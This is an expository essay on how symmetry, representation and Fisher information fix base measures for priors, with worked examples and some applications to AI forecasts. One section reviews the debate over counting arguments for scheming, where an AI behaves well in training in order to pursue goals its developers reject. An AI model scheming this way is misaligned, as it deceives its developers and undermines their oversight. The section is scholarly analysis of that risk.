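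Bolik and Hofmann add that in many problems other priors match this worst case and do better in other cases. The theorem also assumes enough data to turn the infinite weighting into a usable forecast, so it gives no guarantee to a forecaster with no data. At least for a single location or rate, the order of the changes does not matter, so the left and right measures agree.

### When the changes cover only part of the problem

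A group can determine the whole measure only if its changes can turn any possible value into any other. Suppose a server fails at an unknown rate λ, and each failure destroys data with an unknown probability p. Changing the clock multiplies λ and does nothing to p. The two-observer argument then gives a density of

k(p)/λ

where k can be any function of p. The symmetry determines how to weight the rates and leaves the probabilities entirely open.

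Jaynes's general rule was to compare the number of parameters in the symmetry group with the number in the problem. If the group has fewer, it determines the prior only in part. For a location μ and a scale σ, for example, invariance under changes of scale alone gives the prior k(μ)/σ, where k is an arbitrary function.

An orbit is the set of values that the changes can reach from one starting value. Rotations can point an arrow on a flat surface in any direction but can't change its length, so each orbit is a circle. Haar measure spreads weight evenly around each circle but doesn't determine how to divide weight between a small circle and a large one. *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (2026) uses a prior of this type, which covers only the orbit of one chosen value.

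The method thus applies to only some problems. Jaynes said in 1968 that the problem statement must suggest a definite group, although he believed that people could often meet this condition by formulating their problems more completely. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter in his book *Probability Theory* (2003), still calls translating prior information into priors the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

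### Weightings with an infinite total

Symmetry under shifts or under changes of unit leads to a base measure with an infinite total. Such a measure cannot be scaled to a total of 1, so it is an improper prior and not a probability distribution.

The whole numbers can't all have the same probability. If each had a probability of one in a million, the first two million would have a total probability of 2. Any other positive value would also give a total above 1 once enough numbers were included, and a value of zero would give a total of zero. A uniform measure on an infinite line has the same problem, because the line divides into infinitely many intervals of length 1. So does dx/x, which gives equal weight to each factor of ten, because there are infinitely many factors of ten above and below any positive number.

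Some theorists avoid this by dropping the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate pieces must add up to the probability of the whole. They can then take a uniform distribution between −n and n and let n grow. The result has a total probability of 1 but gives every bounded range a probability of zero. Such limits are not much use for forecasting a positive quantity. If the prior is flat between 0 and n, the probability of falling below any fixed threshold goes to zero as n grows. If it is log-uniform between 10⁻ⁿ and 10ⁿ, that probability goes to 50% for every threshold.

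Improper priors can also lead to contradictions. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example from the statistician Mervyn Stone. Someone tosses a four-sided die marked a, A, b and B many times and writes down the letters in order. Whenever an a and an A are next to each other, they cancel and disappear, and so do a b and a B. The person then tosses the die once more, and an observer who sees only the resulting string has to judge whether the last toss caused a cancellation.

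Whatever the string was before the last toss, only one of the four letters could cancel its final letter, so the probability of a cancellation is one quarter. But suppose the observer gives all possible earlier strings equal weight. For any string she sees, four earlier strings could have led to it. Three of them are one letter longer than the string she sees, and if the earlier string was one of those, the last toss cancelled a letter. She will therefore always conclude that the probability of a cancellation is three quarters.

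Setting a maximum string length removes the contradiction. The number of possible strings triples with each extra letter, so most strings are close to the maximum. About two thirds of the time, the observer sees a string too long to have resulted from a cancellation. The rest of the time she assigns cancellation a probability of three quarters, so her average is one quarter, the correct value. The infinite weighting has no maximum length, so it omits the cases where cancellation is impossible, which bring the average down.

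In one of Jaynes's two readings of his infinite results, complete ignorance is an idealisation. Any practical problem would change if its starting point moved from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula, or its scale from an atom to a galaxy. People always know something about location and scale, so the argument holds only within some range, where the formulas still apply.

He considered the second reading more constructive. An invariance argument is only the first step towards a prior. It produces the base measure m(x) that maximum entropy requires, but this measure does not represent anyone's realistic state of knowledge. The forecaster then adds what they know as constraints, and the result is usually a proper distribution.

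In the simplest case the constraint is a range. With dx/x as the base measure and limits of 1 and a million, the chance that a quantity is below 1,000 is 50%. Raising the upper limit to a trillion halves that chance to 25%, and the symmetry argument does not determine either limit. Kass and Wasserman similarly argue that a proper prior tends to cause much the same difficulties as an improper one if it is spread widely enough, so impropriety is not the real source of trouble in practice.

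Other knowledge can make the base measure matter less. If a forecaster knows the average and variance of log x from many similar cases, maximum entropy relative to dx/x gives a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve in log x. A flat base measure gives the same distribution, because the two measures differ by a factor of x = e^(log x), and a change in the Lagrange multiplier for the average of log x cancels that factor.

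### Choosing the variable and choosing the measure

Multiplying x by a constant adds a constant to log x, so changing the unit of x shifts log x. The measure dx/x is ordinary length along the log x axis. Deriving dx/x from changes of unit is therefore the same argument as deriving dx from shifts, applied to log x instead of x.

It can be applied to others too. If a forecaster believes that shifts in some variable y leave the problem the same, the base measure is dy, which in terms of x is

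(dy/dx) · dx

Treating shifts in √x as harmless gives a weighting proportional to dx/√x, and treating shifts in 1/x as harmless gives dx/x². This method can produce any smooth, positive weighting, because some change of variable always makes the weighting flat. The forecaster's choice of which shifts are harmless therefore determines the measure.

The argument still has content, because "nobody could tell which clock I used" is a claim about the problem that another person can check. Claiming that shifts in the square root are harmless would need the same kind of reason, which is hard to think of for most quantities.

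There are also intermediate cases. Frank and Smith propose the measure

dx/(1 + bx)

which is nearly flat where x is much smaller than 1/b and close to dx/x where x is much larger. It is length along the axis log(1 + bx). They think it is the natural scale more often than a pure logarithm is, because most problems contain some information about size. For an unknown number between 1 and 100, the choice of b moves the chance of a value below 10 across most of the gap between the uniform and log-uniform answers.

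| Base measure | Chance that x is below 10 |
|---|---|
| dx | 9% |
| dx/(1 + 0.01x) | 12% |
| dx/(1 + 0.1x) | 26% |
| dx/(1 + x) | 43% |
| dx/x | 50% |

Frank and Smith disagree with Jaynes and put such a scale into the constraint, fixing the average of log(1 + bx) instead of the average of x. They say that using the scale as a base measure often gives the wrong distribution. Their main evidence is that their version produces shapes that are common in nature, and they call the case for these scales partly subjective. However, their calculation still has a base measure, because it uses Shannon's integral over x, which gives equal weight to equal lengths of x.

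Forecasters often make the same choice without mentioning symmetry, by dividing a range into equal bins and counting them. The range from 1 to 100 contains 99 bins of width 1. Nine of them are below 10, which gives the uniform prior's 9% probability of a value below 10. If the range is instead divided into 20 bins that each span the same ratio, about 1.26, ten are below 10, which gives the log-uniform prior's 50%.

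Finer bins do not bring the two answers closer together. With bins of width 0.1, 90 out of 990 are below 10, which is still 9%. As the bins shrink, their distribution over the range approaches a fixed density, which is the m(x) in Jaynes's limit. The relabelling argument doesn't help either. It would justify equal probabilities if swapping two bins left the problem the same, but the bins have known positions and widths. Swapping 1 to 2 with 99 to 100 replaces a bin whose endpoints have a ratio of 2 with one whose endpoints have a ratio of about 1.01. The bins were supposed to settle whether that difference matters, so the argument can't assume that it doesn't.

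### Positive quantities that are not scales

Because dx/x applies to so many positive quantities, it is tempting to use it for all of them. Jaynes warned against this with a counterexample. Let μ be a location parameter that can take any value, positive or negative, so that its base measure is dμ. Define a new quantity θ, which is always positive, by

μ = θ − 1/θ

As θ rises from zero towards infinity, μ rises from minus infinity to plus infinity, and each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other. Both therefore describe the same unknown. The change-of-variables rule gives

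dμ = (1 + 1/θ²) · dθ

This is the only base measure for θ that agrees with the flat one for μ, and it differs from dθ/θ. For large θ it is almost flat. If θ lies between 1 and 100, then μ lies between 0 and 99.99, and θ is below 10 when μ is below 9.9. The chance that θ is below 10 is therefore 10%, whereas dθ/θ would have given 50%.

The rule fails here because multiplying θ by a constant does not produce an equivalent problem. Doubling θ from 1 to 2 moves μ by 1.5, and doubling it from 10 to 20 moves μ by 10.05, so no single shift in μ corresponds to doubling θ. Jaynes concluded that dx/x is justified by the quantity being a scale parameter, one that stretches or shrinks the whole distribution of the data as a change of unit would. Some positive quantities have no unit. The ratio of two costs, for example, is the same in dollars and in euros, so the two-clocks argument gives no reason to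 weight it by dx/x.

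## When symmetry leaves the base measure open

Unlike the ratio of two costs, some problems have many symmetries, but applying them in different ways can give different answers. The best-known example is a geometry problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the 1880s.

### Bertrand's chord

An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle. A chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle, is chosen at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's sides?

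If the circle has a radius of 1, a chord is longer than the side when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre. Bertrand gave three ways to find the probability:

- Fix one end of the chord and treat every direction from that end as equally likely. The directions span 180 degrees and the longer chords take up the middle 60, so the probability is 1/3.
- Fix the direction of the chord and treat every distance from the centre as equally likely. Half of the distances are below 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
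- Treat every position of the midpoint inside the circle as equally likely. The longer chords have their midpoints in an inner circle with a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method applies the principle of indifference and implies a density for the same unknown quantity, the chord's distance d from the centre. The table adds a fourth method, which treats all chord lengths as equally likely.

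| What the method spreads evenly | Density of d | Chance of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from one end | 2/(π√(1 − d²)) | 33% |
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 50% |
| Position of the midpoint | 2d | 25% |
| Length of the chord | d/√(1 − d²) | 13% |

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Jaynes disagreed. In 1973 he argued that the details missing from the question determine the answer, because a solution can't depend on something the question leaves out. His argument has three steps:

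1. The question does not mention the circle's orientation, so the density of midpoints per unit of area depends only on their distance r from the centre.
2. It does not mention the circle's size, so a smaller circle with the same centre must have the same formula after rescaling. Only densities proportional to r^(q−2), for some positive q, meet this condition. The chance of a longer chord is then (1/2)^q.
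3. It does not mention the circle's position. Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto the floor, where one straw can cut a chord from each of two overlapping circles. If the centres are a distance b apart, a chord at distance r from the first centre is at distance |r − b cos θ| from the second, where θ is the angle between the line joining the centres and the line from the first centre to the chord's midpoint. The matching sets of midpoints must have equal probability, which requires q = 1.

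The answer is therefore 1/2. Jaynes also threw straws at a circle drawn on the floor, and the chords they made fitted his distribution.

Many physicists found this convincing. But *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) derives Bertrand's other two answers from the same three symmetries. For one of them, suppose someone throws a dart with a straw mounted on it, then turns the straw until the dart marks the middle of a chord. If the circle moves, the dart stays where it is, but the straw has to turn for the dart to mark the middle of the new chord. A patch of floor must have the same probability whichever circle the thrower considers, so the density per unit of area is constant. This requires q = 2, which gives an answer of 1/4.

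To get a probability of 1/3, a person stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle and walks in the direction it points until they reach the edge. There they spin it again and draw a line along it. Changing the circle's size or position does not affect either angle, so those symmetries do not constrain the angles' densities. But the direction the person faces before each spin is arbitrary, so both densities must be constant.

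Drory tested a variant by balancing a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than the triangle's side. That is 34%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the result fits 1/3 and is far from 1/2. Each experiment confirmed a calculation about one physical procedure, but neither can determine what "at random" means in Bertrand's question. Drory concludes that symmetry arguments work well once someone has specified the procedure.

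Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. Jaynes's third step compares chords in different circles that lie on the same line. That suits straws, but nothing in Bertrand's question links a chord in one circle to a chord in another. Shackel adds that the set of chords has no natural measure of its own, and that a suitable choice of measure can produce any probability from 0 to 1.

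Someone who can't choose between the measures might weight them equally and take the average. For Bertrand's three methods the average is 36%, but including the fourth row of the table lowers it to 30%. The result depends on which measures are included, and averaging over infinitely many measures requires a measure over measures, which Shackel points out leads to a regress.

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom (2019) show that maximum entropy also fails to select a unique answer to Bertrand's chord problem. They note that minimum divergence can't fill the gap, because it needs a starting prior and the problem supplies none. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret the paradox as a proof that relabelling the possibilities does not always preserve the probabilities that Haar measure gives them. This interpretation removes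 the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't determine which labels to use.

### The cube factory

Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, gives a simpler example. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm?

| Quantity with a uniform prior | Possible range | Range for edges below 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
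| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

A log-uniform prior gives the same probability under all three descriptions, because area and volume are powers of the edge length. But it requires a minimum size, which the problem does not give. The probability is 77% if the smallest edge is 0.1 cm and 87% if it is 0.01 cm.

The symmetry argument for the log-uniform prior is also weak here. It applies to someone with no idea of the scale, but this person knows the largest edge is 2 cm.

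### Norton on complete ignorance

In the cube factory, a person could claim that the edge is the basic description. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, uses an example from Richard von Mises in which nothing favours one description over the other. A glass contains a mixture of water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. A uniform prior on the first ratio gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water than wine, while a uniform prior on the second gives 1/3.

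If swapping the words "water" and "wine" leaves the problem the same, the probability that there is more wine than water must be 1/2. The log-uniform prior has this symmetry, but so do infinitely many others. Any shape is allowed for the density of the ratio between 1 and 2, and the symmetry then determines the density between 1/2 and 1.

So one symmetry leaves the prior open, but Norton shows that two can be too many. Suppose someone knows only that x lies between 0 and 1. They could describe it instead by 1 − x, or by 1 − √(2x − x²). Both new variables also run from 0 to 1, and making either change twice brings back x. Norton argues that a completely ignorant person must use the same density before and after each change. Both changes reverse the order of the values, which has these consequences:

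- Under the change to 1 − x, the probability that x is below 0.2 equals the probability that it is above 0.8.
- Under the change to 1 − √(2x − x²), the probability that x is below 0.2 equals the probability that it is above 0.4.

The probability that x is between 0.4 and 0.8 must therefore be zero. Starting from 0.5 instead of 0.2 gives zero probability to the interval from 0.13 to 0.5, and other starting points do the same for the rest of the range. Every part of the range then has probability zero, although the total has to be 1.

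Norton blames the assumption that a probability distribution can represent ignorance. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every claim that could be either true or false. They believe "x is below 0.5" exactly as much as "x is below 0.2" or "x is above 0.2". No probability distribution can give every such claim the same probability. Norton accepts that Bayes' theorem can't update this state of ignorance, so it would be no use as an input to a forecasting model.

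Jaynes later replied that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to define a problem. Norton calls this circular, because it dismisses the cases that the method can't handle. Jaynes's reply is still fair for most forecasters, who know what their quantity is and not just its range. Norton accepts equal probabilities when a person knows enough to identify the right way to divide up the possibilities, but he objects to calling the result an ignorance prior.

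Another reply is to represent ignorance by a set of distributions. For the unknown number between 1 and 100, a forecaster who accepts both the uniform and the log-uniform prior would report a 9% to 50% chance that it is below 10. Norton thinks a representation of ignorance should stay the same when every claim is swapped with its negation, and he objects that a set of probability distributions does not. The approach is also hard to use in practice, because the set of all possible distributions gives a range of 0% to 100%, and narrowing the set means choosing base measures again.

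The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to explanatorily basic variables, meaning those that explain the others. If the factory's workers set a machine to a chosen edge length, the edge explains the volume and the answer is 1/2. If they pour a chosen amount of iron into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the edge and the answer is 1/8. This seems the most useful of the replies, because it gives the forecaster a reason to look for facts about the mechanism. But someone who doesn't know how the factory works can't apply it. It also doesn't help in choosing between a quantity and its logarithm, since neither explains the other.

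### Representation and base measure

In all these examples, changing the description changed the answer. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2000) proves that, for finite lists, this happens only because the base measure changes too.

In his example, Mr X can distinguish three outcomes, 1, 2 and 3, while Mrs Y can see only whether the outcome is 1. If each maximizes entropy with equal weights on the outcomes they can distinguish, Mr X gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 and Mrs Y gives it 1/2. But if Mrs Y gives "2 or 3" twice the weight of "1", to match Mr X's weights, she also gets 1/3.

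The general theorem covers any change of representation in which the forecaster can still express the constraints. If the forecaster carries the base measure over to the new representation, maximum entropy gives the same probabilities for everything both representations can express. The answers conflict when the forecaster adopts a new uniform measure for each representation. Conversely, any base measure whose weights are fractions is equivalent to a uniform measure on some finer list of outcomes, so dependence on representation and dependence on the base measure are the same thing.

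When is this dependence harmless? Suppose two servers can each have up to 10 faults, and the forecaster knows only the expected total. Grünwald's results separate three kinds of question:

- If each fault costs $100 to repair, the expected repair cost is correct under every base measure, because it is a multiple of the known expected value.
- The total determines whether there are more than five faults. If the forecaster gives every possible total equal weight, the answer does not depend on how they list the combinations behind each total.
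- The total does not determine how many faults the first server has. The answer still depends on the list, and Grünwald advises against using maximum entropy for such questions unless there is a known base measure.

Requiring the quantities in the constraints to determine the quantity the forecaster wants to guess is less helpful when that quantity is continuous. "Equal weight for every possible total" is clear when the totals are whole numbers, but on a continuous axis it could mean equal weight for equal intervals of x or of log x. A forecaster who knows the average of x still has to choose between them.

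### Symmetries of five AI quantities

Quantities in AI forecasts raise a further problem, because forecasters know a good deal about today's systems. Let C be the training compute that a capability requires, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Let C₀ be the compute of the largest run so far. Changing the unit multiplies both by the same factor q. If two forecasters differ only in their unit, they should use the same formula:

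p(C given C₀) = q · p(qC given qC₀)

Setting q to 1/C₀ gives

p(C given C₀) = (1/C₀) · g(C/C₀)

where g can be any density. Suppose the capability requires between 1 and 100 times today's largest run. A uniform prior on that ratio gives a 9% chance that it is below 10, and a log-uniform prior gives 50%. Both pass the test, because changing the unit does not affect the ratio.

The argument for dC/C works only if C₀ tells the forecaster nothing about C, which is hard to maintain when the forecaster has seen what the largest run can and can't do. Norton has a similar doubt about Jaynes's two observers. They know how their units relate, so their situations are not perfectly symmetrical, and it is plausible but not certain that the difference doesn't matter. A forecaster might still prefer a logarithmic scale because spending and chip performance tend to grow multiplicatively. That may be a good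 reason, but it relies on knowledge about the world rather than ignorance.

| Quantity | Change that might leave the problem the same | What it would establish | Effect of knowing today's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute required | A new unit | dC/C | The known size of today's runs changes with the unit, so any density in C/C₀ passes |
| Calendar date of an event | A new starting year | Equal weight for equal periods | Today's date shifts too, so any density in the time from now passes |
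| Fraction of tasks automated | Swapping "automated" and "not automated" | A 50% chance that the fraction is above one half | The swap fails, because the forecaster knows which tasks AI already does |
| Dimensionless exponent | None that comes from units | Nothing | Past data are evidence about the exponent but do not supply a symmetry |
| Latent ability score | A new zero point | Equal weight for equal intervals of the score | Today's scores shift too, so any density in the gap from today's best score passes |

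Changing the unit says nothing about an exponent because the exponent stays the same. Take the returns to software research and development, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If S is the level of the software and E is the research input, then

S = A · E^r

Measuring E in researcher-years instead of researcher-hours divides it by a constant. The coefficient A changes to compensate, but r stays the same. The invariance condition for r is therefore p(r) = p(r), which every density satisfies.

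Another possible symmetry is replacing r with 1/r, the number of input doublings per software doubling, but a forecaster has little reason to assume it, because research input and software are different things and the forecaster knows which is which. If the replacement did leave the problem the same, r would have a 50% chance of being above 1.

The fraction of tasks also depends on how someone divides work into tasks, and on whether they count tasks, hours or wages. Splitting one automated task into ten raises the fraction without any change in what AI can do. Even if the swap in the table were valid, it would allow densities that are flat, peak in the middle or peak at both ends.

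A latent ability score is a statistical model's estimate of a system's ability, based on many test results. In a common type of model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. This supports giving equal weight to equal intervals of ability if the forecaster knows no current scores.

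If only the ranking of systems is meaningful, though, any change that preserves their order is allowed. Such a change can stretch the interval from 50 to 60 onto the interval from 50 to 90, so both intervals would need the same probability, leaving zero probability between 60 and 90. The same reasoning applies to every other interval, so no distribution satisfies the symmetry.

### Counting possible AI goals

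The choice of what to count can matter just as much for discrete possibilities. One example is the dispute over scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can later pursue goals its developers would reject. A report by Joe Carlsmith sets out a counting argument that, other things being equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer. According to the argument, a system that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so there are "more" schemers that get high reward.

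In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered with a parody. Far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than follow the underlying pattern, so by the same reasoning neural networks should almost always memorise. Their example was a network trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. A training set of 992 problems fixes the answers to those problems and leaves about 10^430,096,561 possible functions. Almost none of these functions add correctly, yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

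The failure occurs even though networks can represent bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got nearly everything right on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The parody is therefore good evidence that counting measure on functions is a poor guide to what training produces.

Defenders of counting arguments replied that they had always meant to count algorithms, not functions, for example by giving a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that short programs count for more. This reverses the result for addition. Suppose a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Programs that list an arbitrary answer to every problem have a combined weight of at most 1, and only one such list in 10⁴²⁶⁷ matches the training data. The program that adds therefore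 outweighs all the matching lists together by a factor of at least 10³⁹⁶⁶.

Belrose objected that this weighting describes an idealised learner that nobody can build, and that it might not tell us much about how neural networks learn. One defender agreed that the weighting was wrong in many ways, but said we should use the measure closest to real training that we can still analyse. Another candidate is parameter volume, the share of a network's possible parameter settings that produce a given behaviour.

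A single artificial neuron illustrates the difference. It has parameters w and b, takes an input x that is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input.

| Measure | Chance that the output ignores the input |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for each function | 50% |
| Parameter volume, w and b both between −1 and 1 | 75% |
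| Parameter volume, w between −10 and 10, b between −1 and 1 | 52.5% |

Parameter volume favours the two simplest functions, but how strongly depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters. For a real network, developers choose the distribution of the starting parameters, which supplies a definite measure, but training then changes the parameters. Belrose pointed out that the claim that schemers occupy more of the parameter space than other systems is empirical and could easily be false. She had not seen anyone argue for it using a realistic model of training.

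Belrose and Pope also questioned whether goals are the right thing to count. In their view, an AI system's goals summarise its behaviour rather than explain it, so even Huemer's rule would not permit equal weights on goals.

A later exchange compared the dispute with Bertrand's chord. One participant argued that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space unless someone builds them in. Another replied that this is a counting argument about spaces, which leads to the same regress as averaging over measures for the chord, and offered an analogy from biology. Perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but legs are common because natural selection often favours them.

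## Deriving a base measure from the test that measures the quantity

When symmetry doesn't determine the base measure, it may be possible to derive one from a planned measurement of the quantity. If an instrument's errors are about one unit at every value, it distinguishes 20 from 30 as easily as 70 from 80, which is a reason to give those two ranges equal weight. If its errors are about 5% of the true value, it distinguishes 1 from 2 as easily as 50 from 100, which is a reason to give equal weight to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys published a rule that derives a base measure in this way from almost any measurement.

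### Fisher information and Jeffreys's rule

Let θ be the unknown quantity, and let p(x|θ) be the probability of getting the data x if θ is the true value. The Fisher information measures how strongly the data depend on θ:

I(θ) = E[(d log p(x|θ)/dθ)²]

Here E means the average over the data the measurement would produce if θ were the true value. The information is high where a small change in θ would noticeably change the probability of the data. Repeating the measurement n times multiplies the information by n, and with enough repetitions the standard error of an estimate of θ is about 1/√(n·I(θ)).

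Jeffreys's rule is to use a prior proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. *Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2022) describes Fisher information as a way to measure distance in standard deviations, so that a range of length L contains about L values that the data can tell apart. With one unknown, the Jeffreys prior gives equal probability to ranges of equal length, measured this way.

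The result does not depend on which variable the forecaster uses. Let φ be another way of expressing θ.

1. By the chain rule, d log p/dφ = (d log p/dθ) · (dθ/dφ).
2. Squaring and averaging gives I(φ) = I(θ) · (dθ/dφ)².
3. Taking the square root gives √I(φ) = √I(θ) · |dθ/dφ|.

Step 3 is the change-of-variables rule for a density. A forecaster who applies Jeffreys's rule to φ therefore gets the same probabilities as one who applies it to θ and then converts the result to φ.

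For the unknown number x between 1 and 100, the choice of variable no longer matters, but the choice of instrument does.

| Planned measurement | Jeffreys prior proportional to | Chance that x is below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A reading with the same error, in units, at every value | 1 | 9% |
| A random count of events that averages x | 1/√x | 24% |
| A reading with the same percentage error at every value | 1/x | 50% |

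The first and last rows match the measures derived from symmetry under shifts and under changes of unit. The number of repetitions doesn't affect the base measure, because it multiplies the information by the same factor everywhere.

### Leaving the most to learn

*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), a long review of the book in which Jeffreys set out his rule, finds almost no motivation for the rule in the book beyond invariance. José Bernardo supplied another motivation in 1979, when he proposed choosing the prior under which a person learns the most from data on average.

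The information gained from one result is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior (the distribution after the data) from the prior, and its average over the possible results is the expected information. This average is low for a narrow prior because the data can hardly change it. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) explains that unlimited repetitions of the test would reveal θ exactly, so in that limit the expected information measures the information missing from the person's knowledge at the start. A reference prior maximises this missing information.

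*The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) made the definition rigorous. For a single unknown and a well-behaved measurement, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior. The definition also covers some measurements where Jeffreys's formula fails, such as a reading that is equally likely to fall anywhere between θ and θ².

The derivation assumes unlimited repetitions, which no real experiment has, because with a fixed amount of data the most informative prior can put all its weight on a few separate values (*Objective Priors*, 2011). *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a single toss of a coin that may be unfair. The expected information from the toss is 0.28 bits under a flat prior on the chance of heads and 0.44 bits under the Jeffreys prior. The maximum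 is 1 bit, under a prior that gives a 50% probability to "always heads" and 50% to "always tails".

Hardly anyone would believe that about a coin. Berger and his co-authors exclude such priors by requiring a positive density at every possible value. This requirement is sensible, but the need for it shows that the prior that leaves the most to learn need not describe what a person with little knowledge should believe.

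### An ability score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know the ability t of an AI system and plans to give it a task of difficulty b. A common model makes the chance of a pass

P = 1/(1 + e^(b−t))

so that a system whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. For a result that is either pass or fail, the Fisher information is (dP/dt)²/[P(1 − P)]. In this model dP/dt equals P(1 − P), so

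I(t) = P(1 − P) = 1/[4 cosh²((t − b)/2)]

where cosh u is the average of e^u and e^(−u). The Jeffreys prior is therefore proportional to

1/cosh((t − b)/2)

This prior peaks at t = b, where a pass and a fail are equally likely and the result is most informative. With 100 tasks of difficulty b, the standard error of the estimated ability would be about 0.20 for a system at b and 0.47 for a system at b + 3. Far above b, almost every system passes every task, so the test can't separate them. The prior therefore has a finite total, even though t can be any number.

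The chance that t exceeds some value a is

1 − (2/π) · arctan(e^((a−b)/2))

The table applies this formula with a = 3 to three single-task plans. The last row comes from adding the information from the two tasks and then integrating numerically.

| Planned test | Chance that t exceeds 3 | Chance of passing a task of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One task of difficulty 0 | 14% | 18% |
| One task of difficulty 3 | 50% | 50% |
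| One task of difficulty 6 | 86% | 82% |
| Two tasks, of difficulty 0 and 3 | 33% | 35% |

All four rows describe the same untested system. An evaluator who swaps an easy task for a hard one learns nothing about the system, but the default probability that it is highly capable rises from 14% to 86%. With one planned task, the prior gives the system a 50% chance of passing, however hard the task is.

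Evaluators may choose hard tasks because they already know that easy ones no longer challenge current systems. That knowledge is a good reason to expect high ability, and the evaluator should add it to the prior explicitly. Jeffreys's rule would shift the prior in the same way even if the evaluator had picked the task at random.

The choice of planned tasks still affects the forecast after results arrive. Suppose the system passes a task of difficulty 0. An evaluator who planned only that task now gives a 28% chance that t exceeds 3. Another evaluator, who planned tasks of difficulty 0 and 3 from the start, gives 50% after the same pass. If the first evaluator then decides to add the harder task, the rule requires her to replace her original prior, and her probability rises from 28% to 50% before the system attempts that task. Mattingly and colleagues acknowledge that a second experiment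 may require this kind of change, which Bayes' theorem does not describe.

### The likelihood principle

Statisticians discuss this problem in terms of the likelihood principle. Under this principle, all the information the data contain about θ is in the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of θ. Results that could have occurred but did not are therefore irrelevant to inferences about θ.

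Fisher information is an average over all the results that could occur, so the Jeffreys prior can violate the likelihood principle. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and only the last toss lands heads. The Jeffreys prior for θ, the chance of heads, depends on when they had planned to stop, even though the tosses are the same. If they had planned to toss the coin ten times, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2) and the posterior mean of θ is 14%. If they had planned to stop at the first head, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2) and the posterior mean is 9.5%.

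Dennis Lindley considered this a mistake that Jeffreys might have recognised. His *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009) points out that Jeffreys condemned significance tests for using results that did not occur. Jeffreys regarded the chance of heads as a real property of the coin, so ignorance of it should not depend on how someone plans to study the coin. *Rejoinder* (2009), the reply to Lindley and other commentators, accepts the point and calls it the standard example of the conflict.

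Berger and colleagues defend averaging over possible data on practical grounds. They design each reference prior to work well over repeated use with a specified model. This defence suits an evaluator who will run the test and report the results, since the data will usually outweigh the prior. It is weak for a forecast published before the test, because the reader sees only 14% or 50%, and the planned test that explains the difference may never take place.

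### Ratings from paired comparisons

Some evaluations have no tasks of known difficulty. Instead, judges compare the outputs of two AI systems and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns these results into ratings. If d is system A's rating minus system B's, the chance that A wins a comparison is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is the ability formula with system B in place of the task, so the Jeffreys prior on d for one pair of systems is proportional to 1/cosh(d/2).

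*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) compares this prior with one flat in the chance of winning and one flat in d. The flat prior on d is improper, so its row in the table gives the limits as the allowed range of d grows.

| Prior | Chance that A leads by more than 3 | Chance of one win each in two comparisons | Chance that A wins again after one win |
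|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in the chance of winning | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| Jeffreys | 14% | 25% | 75% |
| Flat in the rating difference | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A rating lead of 3 means that A wins 95% of the time. The prior that is flat in rating difference, which symmetry under shifts would support, puts nearly all of its weight on differences so large that one system always wins. After a single comparison, an evaluator using this prior would be certain that the winner will also win the next one.

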